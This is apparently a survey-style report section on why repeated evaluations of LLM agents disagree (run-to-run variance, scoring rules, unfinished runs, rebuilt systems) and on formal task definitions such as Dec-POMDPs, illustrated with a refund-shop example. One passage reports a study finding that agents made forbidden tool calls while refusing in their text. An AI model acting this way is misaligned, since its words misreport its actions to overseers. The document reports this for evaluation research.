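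At temperature 0, the same model in the same harness solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the issues, a slightly wider range. Lowering the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation of the scores for any combination and increased it for some, though ten runs give only a rough estimate. Another model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the issues at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. A team that lowers the temperature to make its system repeatable may therefore make it perform worse without reducing the variation.

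The total score can also stay steady while individual results change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test scenarios. The agent's overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but half of the scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. *ORAgentBench* (2026) found the same kind of instability in operations research, which covers problems such as scheduling, and *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found it in a set of 87 benchmark tasks.

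| Study | Tasks | Runs of each task | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentLens* | 32 | 5 | 31 | 15 |
| *ORAgentBench* | 107 | 3 | 47 | 14 |
| *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* | 87 | 5 | 24 | 12 |

These studies used different tasks and models, so the rows can't be used to rank the agents. In each study, though, at least half of the tasks an agent could solve were ones it sometimes failed.

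*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* also compared its new runs with scores already on record. Among the tasks whose scores changed, those with a recorded success did worse on average in the new runs, and those with a recorded failure did better. This is regression to the mean, since a task with a recorded success is more likely than average to have had a lucky run. The drops and gains nearly cancelled out in the average over all tasks, so a team that looked only at that average would have missed them.

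Even the measured amount of variation differed between sets of runs. In one set with Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scores varied on 25.3% of the 87 tasks. In another set with the same configuration and 50 of those tasks, they varied on 46%. If those 50 had been chosen at random, scores should have varied on about 13 of them, but they varied on 23. Unless someone picked unusually unstable tasks, five runs per task were too few to find all the unstable ones.

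*SaaS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on real business software. One of its tasks, handling an expense reimbursement, is a closer match to the refund shop. A Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Doubao was the most repeatable of these systems, but it performed poorly, scoring 0.10 in all three runs.

### What chance alone can do

If a system succeeds 80% of the time and its runs are independent, the probability that eight runs all succeed is

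0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17.

A shop that watched this system handle one refund would probably be satisfied, but the system would make at least one mistake in five out of every six batches of eight refunds.

Researchers call the probability that *k* runs all succeed pass^k, and the probability that at least one of them succeeds pass@k. Suppose they run each of *N* tasks *m* times, and task *i* succeeds *cᵢ* times. They can then estimate

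pass^k = (1/*N*) Σᵢ C(*cᵢ*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Each fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain only successes. For a task that succeeded in 8 out of 10 runs, there are 252 possible sets of five runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so this task contributes 22% to pass^5.

The 17% figure is correct only if every case is equally hard. At the other extreme, if the system always succeeded on 80% of the cases and always failed on the rest, 80% of cases would succeed eight times in a row. Real systems lie between these extremes. Devstral-2, the strongest model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 63.5% of the issues in an average run. If all the issues had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 10% of them five times in a row, but the actual figure was 49.1%. One can therefore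 learn little about consistency from an average success rate without repeating the individual cases.

The same randomness can be useful. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the issues on the first attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts. Repeated attempts help a programmer who can run tests and keep the attempt that passes, but they help the shop much less because payments are risky to retry.

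The choice of tasks adds a separate uncertainty. If a system solves 30 out of 50 tasks, its score is 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 46% to 74%. A second team with an equally good system and its own 50 tasks could score 50% or 70% by chance. Running the same 50 tasks many more times would give a precise score for those tasks, but it would not show how the system does on others.

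Two systems are easier to compare when they attempt the same tasks, but detecting a small gain still takes many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports the sample sizes that Bjarnason and colleagues calculated for SWE-bench Verified. Detecting a gain of 2 percentage points takes about 9 runs, and detecting 1 point takes about 36. The textbook formula for comparing two averages gives almost the same numbers if single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed, so many published improvements of one or two points would take a lot of computing to confirm.

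### What a second team has to guess

Once a team knows how much its own runs vary, it can ask whether another team's result differs by more than that. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, varied five parts of an agent's set-up on purpose:

- how much information the prompt gave about the right method
- whether the agent wrote out its reasoning and kept it
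- how firmly the prompt told it to check its work
- how long it could run (5, 10 or 20 minutes)
- which of three Qwen models drove it

This gave 432 combinations, and the team ran each of them five times on four scientific tasks, for 8,640 runs. On three of the tasks, the agent could do well only by finding and operating a specialist model, for example one that estimates from a galaxy's image how far its light has shifted towards red. The main measure was the share of the gap between the general model and the specialist that the agent closed:

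*G* = (*S* − *B*) / (*R* − *B*).

Here *S* is the agent's score, *B* the score of the language model on its own, and *R* the score of the specialist model.

About 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same set-up. This figure excludes runs that did little better than a trivial answer. When Wiedmann and colleagues included those runs, the share rose to about 61%. Comparing one run of each of two set-ups therefore shows mostly noise, even when the set-ups really differ in performance.

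#### Information and starting state

The amount of information had the largest effect on all three tasks. Results at the best and worst levels of information differed by 1.5 to 1.9 times the standard deviation between repeated runs. For model size, the difference was 0.2 to 1.3 times that standard deviation. More information also made runs cheaper and shorter.

All the agents in this experiment got the task description, the data and the required answer format. The extra information was advice on method, which a complete statement of the task could leave out. It named the specialist model, then explained how to load it, and at the highest level gave a full recipe. The experiment shows that two teams will get different scores if their prompts reveal different amounts of the method. It doesn't test what happens when the goal itself is vague, so it supports better task specifications less strongly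 than it first appears to.

A difference in the starting data can have a similar effect. For *MASLab*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) rebuilt more than 20 published methods, most of them multi-agent, in one shared codebase. They found that the original code for MapCoder, Reflexion and EvoMAC prepared the same set of programming problems in different ways. MapCoder had also used a version of HumanEval that included example tests. Anyone who compared it with a system that lacked those tests would have been comparing results on two different tasks, both called HumanEval.

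#### Time limits and unfinished runs

Wiedmann and colleagues found that, with the large model, longer time limits raised both the share of runs that finished and the score. With the small and medium models, more runs finished but the average score fell, perhaps because an agent with a bad plan had enough time to carry it out and submit the result. When they repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, time mattered more than information. Because the direction of the effect depends on the model, a second team that doesn't know the original time limit cannot correct for it with a general rule.

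The way a study counts unfinished runs can reverse its conclusion. In one task, agents had to predict how RNA molecules fold, and only 61.7% of runs finished. Those runs closed 85.4% of the gap on average. In a DNA task, 89.3% of runs finished, and they closed 84.4% on average. The RNA task looks slightly easier if only finished runs count, but much harder if unfinished runs count as no improvement, because the averages then fall to about 53% for RNA and 75% for DNA.

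The refund shop has to make the same decision. Suppose it handles 100 messages, gets 72 right and 18 wrong, and loses its connection to the bank in the other 10. Its success rate is 72% if those 10 count as failures and 80% if they are excluded. Both calculations are legitimate, so a second team can't know which one to use unless the rule is stated.

### The same runs, scored differently

Scoring code contains many unreported decisions about which runs count and how. Masters and colleagues read the code of 50 popular repositories that compute scores for agent research. None reported beside the main score how many runs had failed, crashed or been left out. SWE-bench's code, for example, counts a crashed container as a failure but leaves an attempt that produces an empty patch out of the total. FastChat, which asks a language model to rate answers, leaves out an answer if it cannot find a rating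 in the model's reply.

To measure the effect, Masters and colleagues took stored results and changed only the rule that turned them into a score.

| Benchmark | Change of rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | Another way of extracting and running the code | 0.6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Missing patches left out instead of counted as failures | The gap between two systems falls from 15.6 to 13.3 points |
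| BrowseComp (web research) | A language model judges the answers instead of a fixed rule | 4.2 points |
| τ-bench (customer service) | Sequence of tool calls instead of final database state | 16.9 points, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet change places |
| MLE-bench (data-science contests) | Gold medal required instead of a place in the top half | The pass rate falls from 34.2% to 13.3% |

The effect is small for short programs and large for tasks with many steps, because those leave more to decide. The rows show different kinds of disagreement. In the SWE-bench row, two teams might well have meant to measure the same thing. A gold medal and a place in the top half are two different success predicates, and readers would not confuse them if each report stated which one it used. The τ-bench row reflects the distinction between utility and conformance. If the Payer sends the right sum after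 an unnecessary lookup, the run passes a check of the refund record but may fail a strict comparison of tool calls.

The choice of scale can also mislead. In the galaxy task, the agents that Wiedmann and colleagues tested had an average raw score of −0.109, slightly worse than the trivial answer's 0, yet they closed 75% of the gap on average. That percentage is high because the general model on its own scored −2.701, so low that the trivial answer would have closed 78% of the gap. Wiedmann and colleagues therefore also report how many runs clearly beat the trivial answer, and more than half of the finished runs in this task did not.

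#### When the exact rule is the wrong one

In *MASLab*, Huang and colleagues found an even larger difference when they scored several methods on the same mathematics problems using five different procedures. AgentVerse, which recruits a team of agents for each problem, got 79.0% under one procedure and 25.6% under another. Another method, MAV, ranked first under one procedure and tenth under another.

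They then compared the five procedures with human checks. Two used a language model to compare the answer with the correct one, and both agreed with the humans more than 98% of the time. The other three used fixed rules to find and match text, and agreed with the humans 65.7%, 41.7% and 27.3% of the time. So AgentVerse probably scored low because the scorer didn't recognize correct answers in an unexpected form.

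This complicates the claim that tasks need formal definitions. The fixed rules were the more formal scorers, since any team could run them and get the same verdicts, but those verdicts were often wrong. A formal success predicate makes scores reproducible even if it measures the wrong thing. It can work well if the task also fixes the form of the answer, because the rule can then check a predictable part of the output. In the shop example, a program can compare a sum in euros with the refund record without interpreting a sentence.

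### Rebuilding published systems

Huang and colleagues also show how much work it takes to rebuild a system from its published code. They checked their versions against the originals step by step, and their notes list many repairs:

- The code for LLM-Debate, in which several agents criticize one another's answers, did not run as published and often failed to extract the final answer. The repaired version performed much better.
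- For MetaGPT, they replaced a complicated communication system with a simple sequence of steps, after finding that the original structure did not work on standard programming problems.
- For OWL, whose agents use web tools, they limited retries and web access to save money. The web tool was also occasionally unstable.

Each repair is sensible, but it makes the system slightly different from the one in the original paper. If LLM-Debate does better in *MASLab* than in the original experiments, the improvement may come from the repairs rather than from the idea behind LLM-Debate.

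Some of the rebuilt methods closely matched the originals. AFlow, which uses a language model to design a workflow, reached 65.2% accuracy in the new code and 65.1% in the official code. Huang and colleagues report that the new code for ADAS, another method of this kind, produced exactly the same output as the original at temperature 0 with GPT-3.5, so variation at temperature 0 is common but not inevitable.

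These cases count against the strictest form of the reproducibility claim, since nobody had written a formal specification of what AFlow's agents should do. They don't refute it, because the mathematics problems had known answers, which gave both versions a success predicate. Huang and colleagues also had the official code to compare with, which made their job easier than it would have been with only the paper.

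The choice of model is another reason why rankings don't carry over. On Llama-3.3-70B, AgentVerse raised the average score from 58.9% for a single model to 61.2%, but on Qwen-2.5-72B it lowered the average from 62.1% to 61.2%. Some of these differences may be due to chance. One of the ten benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so the gap between 23.3% and 33.3% on it is three problems.

### What has to come out the same?

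A second team can't tell whether it has reproduced a result unless it knows what the result is. In *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem*, Snelleman, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found that few AI papers state a hypothesis in advance. Most give a research question and some findings, and the reader has to work out which claim the experiment was supposed to support.

Snelleman and colleagues call a study reproducible if independent investigators can use its documentation to conduct similar experiments whose outcomes support the original hypotheses. They represent each study as a graph. Hypotheses lead to experiments, each experiment takes data and a method and produces outcomes, an analysis turns the outcomes into results, and an interpretation links the results back to the hypotheses. A reproduction succeeds if its results pass the original test and so support the same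 interpretation, even if the numbers differ. It can also succeed for one part of the graph and fail for another.

They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract this graph from 20 papers, and each paper's first author checked the result. The model found all the hypotheses and experiments in 75% of the papers, but these authors wanted to reword 66% of the hypotheses, and about 70% of the result values were wrong or missing. The model was better at recovering the general idea of a study than the numbers a second team would have to match.

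The test is a favorable one because at least 12 of the 20 papers have an author from Snelleman's team. It also leaves out the hardest part, which is using the graphs to reproduce a study. And the graph describes a scientific paper, so it can't directly serve as a task specification for agents. The manager should still adopt one distinction the graph makes. A claim such as "our agents handle 80% of refunds correctly" needs both a definition of a correct refund and a separate rule for deciding whether another team's 74% supports it.

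### What the reporting standards ask for

Masters and colleagues want researchers to publish the record of each run, which they call a rollout, and not only the score. Their proposed rollout card has four parts:

- *The rollout record* holds the task, the environment, every message and tool call, the files produced, the timing, and any failures or cancellations. It also says which agent did what, so a multi-agent run does not shrink to a final answer.
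- *The list of reporting rules* says how each published score came out of the record, with the version of the scoring code.
- *The drops manifest* says what each score ignored, including any runs or fields that the analysis left out.
- *The release information* covers anything withheld for reasons such as privacy or licensing.

With such a card, another team could see the ten lost connections and calculate either 72% or 80%, so the shop would not have to commit permanently to one figure.

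Researchers can also use stored runs to answer new questions. Masters and colleagues examined 4,855 responses that an earlier benchmark had classified as safe based on what the agents wrote. In 1,002 of them, the agents had made forbidden tool calls, and in 997 of those they had also refused the request in their text. In a separate release of multi-agent runs, Masters and colleagues found that the median failed run used 78,523 tokens, compared with 11,586 for the median successful one. The success rate alone would have hidden this difference. Long discussions may not cause the failures, though, because harder tasks could produce both.

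Other proposals focus on statistics. Bjarnason and colleagues ask researchers to run each task several times, calculate how many runs are needed to detect the expected gain, and report both pass@k and pass^k. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, want a confidence interval on every score and a package of evidence that includes the exact versions of the data and the settings used to generate text. They haven't yet tested the framework in practice.

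None of these standards requires a formal task specification. A rollout card must include the task, but that could be just the manager's two original sentences, and a second team would still have to guess which currency she meant. The card would at least show how the first team's agents had interpreted the task. Masters and colleagues also accept that a card can't stop a team from choosing a flattering metric, though it lets others see the choice and try a different metric.

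### Which remedy fits which cause

A task specification can define which runs count as the same result, although it doesn't make the runs identical. Suppose that in one run the Checker reads the policy once, the Payer sends 80 euros, and the customer gets a two-line reply. In another run the Checker reads the policy three times, the Payer sends 80 euros, and the reply is a full page. In a third run the Payer sends 80 euros twice. All three differ when compared token by token, but under the shop's specification the first two are the same result and the third is a failure.

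The specification has to distinguish the outcomes that matter. If it returns only true or false, a run that pays nothing and a run that pays twice both count as failures, although paying twice costs the shop money. For a claim about many runs, the specification also has to state the number of cases and a tolerance, because a single success or failure can't confirm or refute a success rate of 80%.

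The table gives the main remedy for each cause of disagreement, though several causes need more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | Main remedy | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | More runs | Shows how often each outcome occurs |
| Rounding and batching on a shared server | More runs | Measures the variation but doesn't remove it |
| Too few test cases | More runs, on new cases | Narrows the interval around the score |
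| Different data or information at the start | Task specification | Fixes the starting state |
| Different time limits or stopping rules | Task specification | States when a run ends and how an unfinished one counts |
| Different definitions of success | Task specification | Fixes the success predicate |
| Different prompts, models, tools or message order | System description | Lets another team build the same system |
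| Crashed or omitted runs | Recorded traces | Lets others recalculate the score |
| Websites and records that change | Recorded traces | Preserve what the agents saw at the time |
| A hosted model that its provider has changed or withdrawn | None | The old system no longer exists to run again |

For the last cause, others can still use recorded traces to check the old score, but nobody can produce new runs to compare with it. A second team can only replace the original model with another. If the shop has a task specification, that team can give the new model the same job and judge it by the same test, which allows a fair comparison of the two models but does not reproduce the original result.

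## What must a complete task definition contain?

The manager's request names only a job, a limit and a prohibition. A complete definition has eight parts: the starting state, the information that agents can observe, the permitted actions, the effects of those actions, the goal, the constraints, the budget with its stopping rule, and the success predicate. Most of these are easy to forget, because anyone who works in the shop takes them for granted. (Some jobs have a goal that people only discover along the way, so parts of their definition have to stay blank at first.)

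### The parts, and what happens without them

The starting state is everything that exists before the agents act. For the shop, this is the customer's message, the order record, the policy and the refund record. The refund record has to include refunds from earlier runs, or the agents can refund an old order again. Anyone who reports a success rate also has to specify the mix of starting states. Suppose a system handles 95% of small refunds correctly but only 60% of those that need approval. The same system scores 93% if one message in twenty needs approval and 81% if two in five do.

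The definition should also state what each agent can see. If one team lets its Payer read the refund record and another doesn't, only the first Payer can notice a duplicate. The definition should also state what each piece of information refers to, because a true figure about the wrong month is easy to accept. In *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 decision tasks in which a main agent had to collect facts from colleagues with private records. When all the colleagues answered properly, GPT-5.6 Sol got 98.7% of the tasks right and Claude Opus 5 got 96.7%. In another version, one colleague first replied about the wrong place, period or measure, such as by giving the result of an April clearance when the task required March. Accuracy fell to 45.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 90.7% for Claude Opus 5. In more than half of these runs, GPT-5.6 Sol never followed up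 to correct the reply. The tasks were complete, so the study didn't test bad definitions. But if the definition required a date with every answer, a program could reject the April result without relying on the model to notice it.

A list of permitted actions stops agents from doing the job in a way nobody wanted. Without one, the Payer might send a voucher, or the Checker might write the approval itself. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) replaces free conversation with a small set of steps such as "draft section", "unit-test" and "finalize", each with conditions that must hold before and after it.

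A complete task definition must say what each action changes, including what changes when the action fails. Otherwise, an agent that makes payments may treat a lost confirmation as a failed payment and pay again.

A complete task definition needs both a goal, which is the outcome the agents should bring about, and constraints, which limit how they may do it. For example, if agents must make a payment but only after getting approval, they could satisfy the constraint by never paying, or reach the goal by paying before they have approval.

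The budget limits time, money or steps, and the stopping rule defines when a run ends and how an unfinished one counts. The shop's success rate in the previous section could be 72% or 80% because nobody had written this rule. In *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents*, a run ends when the agents successfully finish their work, hand it to a human or reach a safety timeout.

A task definition needs a success predicate as well as a goal, because the goal may not specify how to score partial completion. *Learn as Individuals, Evolve as a Team* (2025) gives its agents household goals, such as carrying two bananas and an apple to the bed, and rewards them for how much of the goal they complete, so delivering the bananas without the apple presumably earns something. Paying half a refund should probably count as a failure, but an evaluator can't tell that from a goal such as "pay what is due".

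### The standard mathematical form

Researchers usually write cooperative tasks as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each agent acts on what it alone has seen, and "partially observable" means that this may be less than the whole state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the agents' actions. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define a Dec-POMDP as a tuple, or ordered list, of seven elements:

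⟨*I*, *S*, *A*, *T*, *R*, *Ω*, *O*⟩.

| Element | Meaning | In the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| *I* | The finite set of agents | Reader, Checker, Payer |
| *S* | The finite set of states, including an initial state *s*₀ | Every combination of message, orders, refund entries, approvals and bank confirmations |
| *A* | The joint actions, each made up of one action per agent | The Reader extracts an order, the Checker sets a sum or asks for approval, the Payer pays, and any of them may wait |
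| *T* | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action | A payment adds a refund entry, and the bank loses the confirmation in, say, 1% of cases |
| *R* | The reward for each state and joint action, shared by the whole team | 1 point for a correct refund, −10 for a double refund |
| *Ω* | The joint observations, each made up of one observation per agent | The Reader sees the message, the Checker sees the Reader's note, and the Payer sees the Checker's decision |
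| *O* | The probability of each joint observation, given the joint action and the state it led to | The Payer sees a confirmation only if the bank sends one |

Each agent follows a policy, which picks its next action from its own history of actions and observations. (This has nothing to do with the shop's refund policy.) The team's objective is to find the set of policies that maximizes the expected total reward,

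𝔼[Σₜ *R*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*)], summed over *t* = 0, …, *h* − 1,

where *sₜ* is the state at step *t*, *aₜ* the joint action, and *h* the horizon, the number of steps before the run ends. Bernstein and colleagues study runs that never end, so they multiply later rewards by shrinking discounts to keep the sum finite.

The form has an obvious place for most of the eight parts, and the horizon serves as a crude stopping rule. It has no separate place for constraints or a success predicate. An author has to turn them into rewards or, for constraints, make the forbidden actions impossible.

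A complete Dec-POMDP can still be extremely hard to solve. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in the early 2000s that deciding whether any set of policies can reach a given total reward is NEXP-complete, even for two agents (*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, 2013). No algorithm can therefore decide this in polynomial time for every task, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time.

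A small example helps show why. If an agent has three actions and three possible observations, and the run lasts four steps, its policy must choose an action for each of 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 possible observation histories. That allows 3⁴⁰ policies, or about 10¹⁹. Three such agents have about 2 × 10⁵⁷ combinations of policies. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem remains NEXP-complete even when a set of goal states replaces general rewards.

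The theorem is about finding the best possible policies, so it doesn't affect the shop's auditor, who can check a finished refund with a few lookups in the records.

### Where the form fits language agents badly

A Dec-POMDP includes the agents, so it mixes the task with part of the system description. If the shop merged the Checker and the Payer, it would have a new Dec-POMDP but the same task. A task definition can keep the two separate by stating what information exists and what nobody may do, and leaving the division of labour to the system description.

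#### Actions made of text

*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) adapts the form to language models by adding a token vocabulary, a context window length and a maximum response length. An action is then any sequence of tokens up to the maximum response length, and messages to other agents count as actions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of exactly 100 tokens. The definition is precise but nearly useless as a list of permitted actions, because it rules out only responses that are too long.

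It helps to restrict actions at the point where an agent's text takes effect. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), a system for teams of different robots, a function translates each robot's observations into natural language, and a language model then picks an executable action. The shop can likewise let the Payer write anything in its notes, as long as only a payment call with an order number and a sum can move money.

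#### Unknown probabilities

Nobody knows the probability that a customer will answer a question within a day, so *T* can't be written down for the shop. Chen and colleagues include *T* in their definition but train their agents on sampled episodes, in which the environment supplies the next state. This works for Minecraft, one of their test environments, because another team can run the same game, but another team can't get the shop's customers.

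A definition can instead list the possible outcomes without their probabilities. A payment call either adds an entry and returns a confirmation, adds an entry but returns no confirmation, or does nothing. This list is enough to check whether the Payer's behaviour could ever lead to a second refund, but not to calculate how often a refund will fail.

#### Goals that do not fit into a number

Turning "never refund an order twice" into a penalty changes its meaning. Suppose a correct refund earns 1 point, no refund earns 0, and a double refund loses 10. The Payer has sent the money, no confirmation has arrived, and the payment went through with probability *p*. If the Payer does nothing, it earns *p* points on average. If it pays again, it averages (1 − *p*) − 10*p*. Paying again scores higher whenever *p* is below 1/12, so an agent that maximizes this reward would accept a risk of up to about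 8% of paying twice. A penalty of 1,000 points lowers that limit to about 0.1%, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. The task definition therefore has to state the ban as a constraint, separate from the reward.

Other goals are hard to turn into numbers because people can't say exactly what they want. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, note that complete and accurate measures of success are often unavailable. They ask an annotator, who may be a human or an AI model, to compare two runs and choose the better one. A reward model then learns scores that explain these choices. If two runs have scores *r* and *r*′, it predicts that the annotator will prefer the first with probability

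1 / (1 + exp(−(*r* − *r*′))).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Agents trained on such comparisons did nearly as well on writing, coding, tool use and travel planning as agents trained with fixed, well-defined rewards. Comparisons could help the manager if she can recognize a polite reply but can't define one. But the model still assumes that a true reward exists and that the annotator knows it. An auditor also can't tell from a comparison alone whether a single run was good enough.

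Chen and colleagues divide the state into a part the system can access and a hidden part held by the user, and the reward depends only on the accessible part. If only the manager knows what she means by "100", that meaning can affect what happens during a run but not the reward.

#### Turns and conventions

The standard form also assumes that all agents act at once in every step. An author can represent the shop's sequence by having two agents wait while the third works, but real customers can send messages at any time.

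A complete definition also doesn't specify how the agents should coordinate. In one game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), an agent driven by Gemini 3 Pro had to decide whether a switched-on light should mean "cat" or "dog". It found no inherent reason to prefer either, and considered taking a guaranteed 5 points instead of trying for 10. Agents need a shared convention in such a case, but it belongs in the system description rather than the task definition, because either code would accomplish the task.

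### Tasks as constraints

Distributed constraint reasoning uses a simpler form without probabilities. A task consists of variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and constraints on which values can go together. Each agent controls some of the variables, and the agents exchange messages until they have a complete assignment. If every constraint is compulsory, the task is a distributed constraint satisfaction problem. If the constraints carry penalties or preferences, it is a distributed constraint optimization problem, and the agents look for the assignment with the best total.

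*Agentic LLMs and Distributed Constraint Reasoning* (Picard, Yeoh and Zivan, 2026) uses the example of researchers planning trips to a conference. Each researcher has an agent that arranges shared cars with the others while keeping the researcher's preferences private. Within each trip, separate agents book the flight and the hotel, and the dates must match.

The customer in the previous section received a lamp with a cracked base and no shade. The Reader controls the category, which is "damaged" or "missing part". The Checker controls the sum allowed and the Payer controls the payment, and each of these can be 0, 30 or 120 euros. Without constraints there are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible assignments. The policy allows 120 euros for damage and 30 for a missing part, and the payment must equal the sum allowed. Two assignments satisfy these constraints, one for each category. A program that lists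 them would show, before any payment is made, that the policy doesn't say which category applies when an item is both damaged and missing a part. If the manager adds a rule that damage takes precedence, only the 120-euro assignment remains.

In *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, Huang et al. use a similar check to build their tasks. A program confirms that the full evidence leads to exactly one answer, and that the answer becomes uncertain if any necessary colleague's evidence is missing. This and their other automatic checks rejected 296 of 1,296 candidate tasks (22.8%). The shop could also use the check on missing evidence. If the Checker can always find the right sum without the Reader's note, the shop may not need a Reader.

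Constraints can also express the ban on second refunds. Picard and colleagues mention the "all-different" constraint, which requires every variable in a group to have a different value. Applied to the order numbers of all refunds, it prevents any order from being refunded twice. A program can break this constraint down into comparisons of pairs, which for 100 refunds means 4,950 comparisons.

This form does not represent time by default. An assignment can record that the sum is 120 euros and that an approval exists, but it can record that the approval came before the payment only if the author adds variables for when things happen. Most models also allow messages between agents to arrive late but not to get lost. A Dec-POMDP can represent both sequence and uncertainty, so the shop's definition needs elements of each form.

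Picard and colleagues hope that language models will translate people's wishes into constraints, a step that has always made constraints hard to use. They propose research directions but report no experiments of their own, and they warn that current models often write logical statements with valid syntax and the wrong meaning. For example, "every refund has an approval" and "some refund has an approval" are both valid formulas, but they state different requirements.

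### Does the field ignore its own past?

Research on multi-agent systems goes back to the 1980s, and both of these forms are older than LLM agents. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, accuse much of the work on LLM agents of borrowing the older field's vocabulary while ignoring its principles. They fear that researchers will waste time on problems that others have already addressed. Part of their criticism concerns the environment, everything outside the agents that they perceive and act on, which they describe along five dimensions:

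- *Observability* is how much an agent can know about the environment and the other agents. In the shop, each agent sees only part of the records.
- *Predictability* is how far the environment is deterministic. A payment has a predictable effect unless the confirmation gets lost.
- *Temporality* is whether successive states depend on one another. Today's refund rules out another one tomorrow.
- *Evolution* is whether the environment changes in steps or continuously. The refund record changes one entry at a time.
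- *Manipulation* is how freely agents can change the environment. The Payer can move money, and the Reader can't.

This is a useful checklist for the first half of a task definition, but it omits the goal, the constraints, the budget and the success predicate, so two shops with opposite refund policies would have the same description.

La Malfa and colleagues applied the dimensions to about 110 influential papers from 2023 to April 2025, all from the "Benchmark & Evaluation" category of one online reading list. Most of the environments they could classify were partially observable, deterministic, dynamic and discrete, and the vast majority represented the world as text. In a separate search, they found only 22 papers that explicitly modelled or discussed agents working asynchronously, meaning without waiting for turns. By comparison, they cite a list of more than 1,400 papers on multi-agent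 LLM systems.

The review classifies environments but doesn't count how many papers use earlier research, so it supports the complaint that these environments are built around text better than it supports the charge of neglect. Its claim that no environment containing language models can be fully deterministic, because the models aren't, seems too strong. In a Dec-POMDP, a model's randomness belongs to its policy rather than to the environment, so the refund record can respond to a given payment call in the same way every time, even if the Payer's decision to make that call is unpredictable.

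Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal, but La Malfa and colleagues discuss several objections themselves. One is that agents don't need to negotiate because an orchestrator with a fixed workflow can coordinate them well enough. This is fairly convincing for a shop that handles one message at a time, but less so when two messages about the same order arrive together and two Payers start work. Older research on concurrent systems addresses this kind of problem. Another objection is that natural language is good enough for communication between agents. La Malfa and colleagues answer that one method for making it more efficient cut token use by 28% to 73%, but required a resource-intensive optimization that did not carry over to other tasks.

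The papers that use Dec-POMDPs for language agents are a partial reply to the charge of neglect. Christopher Amato, who co-wrote the 2014 paper on policy iteration, also co-wrote the 2026 papers by Chen and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. But using the older theory doesn't guarantee that a task fits it. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* examined 37 scenarios from popular tests of multi-agent learning, a field that routinely uses Dec-POMDPs. In over half of them, agents that reacted only to their latest observation did as well as agents with memory. The scenarios were formally Dec-POMDPs, but agents could often succeed without the reasoning about hidden states that makes Dec-POMDPs difficult.

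### The refund task, defined

The table below defines the shop's task without mentioning any agents. It uses plain words but is precise enough for a programmer to translate nearly all of it into code.

| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| Starting state | One customer message about one order; the order record, with prices in euros at the rate on the day of purchase; the refund record, including entries from earlier runs; the policy, in a numbered version. |
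| Information | The system can read all of the above. Only a human employee can write an approval or a rejection. |
| Permitted actions | Read a record, ask the customer a question, request approval, pay a sum for an order, reply, close the case. |
| Effects | A payment that goes through adds one entry to the refund record, even if the confirmation gets lost. Customers and employees may not answer. |
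| Goal | Pay what is due and tell the customer the decision. |
| Constraints | One order number is one order. No payment for an order that has any refund entry, even a partial one. No payment above 100 euros before an employee has approved that sum for that order. |
| Budget and stopping rule | The run ends when the system closes the case, or after 30 actions or two working days. A run that reaches either limit fails. |
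| Success predicate | True if the system has closed the case and told the customer the decision, the run has paid exactly the sum due and nothing else, no constraint was broken, and every refund that needed approval has an employee's answer. |

The sum due is the amount that the policy allows, with damage taking precedence over missing parts. It is zero if the order already has a refund entry, or if the amount is above 100 euros and no employee has approved it. The success predicate needs its last condition because of this approval rule. Without that condition, a system that never asked for approval could pass by refusing every refund above 100 euros, since the sum due would always be zero.

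Deciding whether a message describes damage still requires judgement. A person can label the messages in test cases in advance, but the auditor has to read a real customer's message.

In one run, a customer paid 110 dollars for a lamp that arrived broken, and the order record gives the price as 96 euros. At the end, the refund record shows a payment of 96 euros without an approval, and the customer has a reply. This run succeeds under the definition. Under the manager's original request, it is wrong if "100" means dollars and right if it means euros, and the request doesn't specify the currency.

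In the second case, a customer bought a lamp for 80 euros and got 30 euros back last week for a scratch. The lamp has now stopped working, and the system pays the remaining 50 euros. It is unclear from the original request whether this is a second refund or the rest of the first. The run fails under the definition because the order already had an entry and the sum due was zero. The manager may well find that too strict and can change the constraint to allow refunds up to the price of the order.

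## Which formats exist for describing the agents and their workflow?

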